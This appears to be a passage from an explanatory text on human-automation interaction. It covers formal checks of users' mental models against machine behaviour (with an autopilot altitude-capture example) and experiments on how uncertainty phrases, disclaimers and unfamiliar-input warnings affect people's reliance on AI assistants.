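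The richer interface also had drawbacks. Drivers using it rated their workload higher (*d* = 0.74) and looked at the instruments more before bends and missing markings. Their trust grew more than the other group's, although they drove no better in three of the four situations. In slow traffic they still scored only 3.8 out of 10, with 10 meaning they confidently rejected the idea that the cruise control could brake enough for any vehicle ahead. A display can apparently increase people's trust in a system without teaching them much about its limits.

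### Checking whether a simple model is enough

Designers can also ask how much a user needs to know. Asaf Degani, who studied cockpit automation, and Michael Heymann, a specialist in control systems, developed a method for answering this. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) describes the method and applies it to an airliner's autopilot. Like Rushby's comparison, the method runs the machine and the user's model side by side, but it also takes into account what the display shows and what the task requires.

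Their small example is a machine with four states and three buttons, here called A, B and C. The user may press anything as long as the machine never enters state 4, which is dangerous. Button C is always safe. The other two depend on the state:

| Current state | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leads to danger | Safe |
| 2 or 3 | Safe | Leads to danger |

The simplest sufficient display distinguishes safe state 1 from safe states 2 and 3, which call for the same choices, and the user has to remember only which button to avoid in each case. A display that showed only "safe" in all three states would leave the user unable to tell whether to press A or B. A display that showed all four states would work but would contain more than the user needs.

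For a larger system, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Describe the machine's states and everything that can change them.
2. Describe the user's model in the same way, for example from the manual.
3. Record which of the machine's changes the user can see, which ones look alike, and which are invisible.
4. Run the two descriptions together and list every combination of machine state and model state that can occur.
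5. Check that the model allows for every change the user can see, and that no event which looks the same to the user can have different results that matter to the task.

If the first check in step 5 fails, the user's model is wrong. If the second fails, the model or display leaves out something the user needs. The results depend on the task, because a distinction that is irrelevant to one goal may be essential to another.

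The autopilot failed the second check. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet, begins levelling off at 26,000 and has reached 26,500 when the pilot selects a lower altitude. The autopilot will still capture 26,200 feet, but if the pilot selects 25,800, the aircraft will keep climbing with no altitude at which to stop. The outcome depends on the altitude at which levelling off began, which no display showed. The manufacturer's training manual gave a different rule, that any selection below the aircraft's current altitude would cancel the capture.

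Degani and colleagues support their analysis with a pilot's report of a similar incident. The crew was levelling off at 27,000 feet when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. They selected the new altitude, but the aircraft climbed slowly to 28,500 before the controller asked about it. But the manual's rule gives the right prediction in this case, because 24,000 feet was below the aircraft. The crew either did not know the rule or did not apply it, and showing them where the levelling off had begun might not have helped. The method can establish that a pilot with a certain model and display could predict what the autopilot will do, but it cannot establish that real pilots would.

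In 2009, Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur published a way to automate the search for a minimal model, the smallest one with which a user always knows which commands the system will accept and what it might do next. Their program merges states that the user never needs to tell apart. For some systems no such model exists, because two situations look identical to the user but allow different commands. The designer must then show the difference or remove it.

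The smallest model may not be the easiest to remember, because these methods count the distinctions a user needs regardless of how often each one matters. A minimal model could still contain a condition that matters once in 500 uses, which is the kind Javaux expected pilots to forget. Removing such a condition is safer when the designer can do it, because users no longer have to notice or remember it. Airbus did this when it changed the A320 mode that could make a descending aircraft climb.

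### Warnings from AI assistants

Nobody can draw a complete diagram of a language model's states, so developers have mostly tried to mark individual answers as doubtful. This lets users see a difference between good and bad answers that would otherwise be hidden, provided that the bad answers are the ones marked.

In 2024 Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models. They also reported in 2025 that people judged accuracy better when the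 wording of an answer matched the model's internal confidence.

Making people more cautious is easier than helping them judge when to rely on a system. In a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, 400 people answered logic or estimation questions, saw a language model's advice, and could then change their answers. The experiment tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain parts, and advice that did not state the answer outright. These measures reduced overreliance, but people also rejected good advice, so they generally did not get better at choosing when to rely on the model. Details in the answer itself may help more. In another 2025 experiment, by Kim and colleagues, 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contained contradictions.

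A warning that an input is unfamiliar is based on how far it differs from the cases the system was trained on. A general warning about such cases reduced overreliance in Chiang and Yin's experiment, but a system can still be right about an unfamiliar case or wrong about a familiar one.

The earlier classifier is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of unusual ones, and unusual cases make up 5% of the work. Suppose a detector gives a warning on 80% of the unusual cases and, by mistake, on 10% of the common ones, whether or not the classifier is right. In 1,000 cases it will give 135 warnings, only about 21 of them on wrong answers. About 47 other wrong answers will come with no warning.

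If unusual cases rise to half the work, the same detector gives 450 warnings, about 163 of them on wrong answers, and now catches nearly three quarters of all errors. The warnings are most useful after conditions change, but by then users may have learned to ignore them during months of ordinary work.
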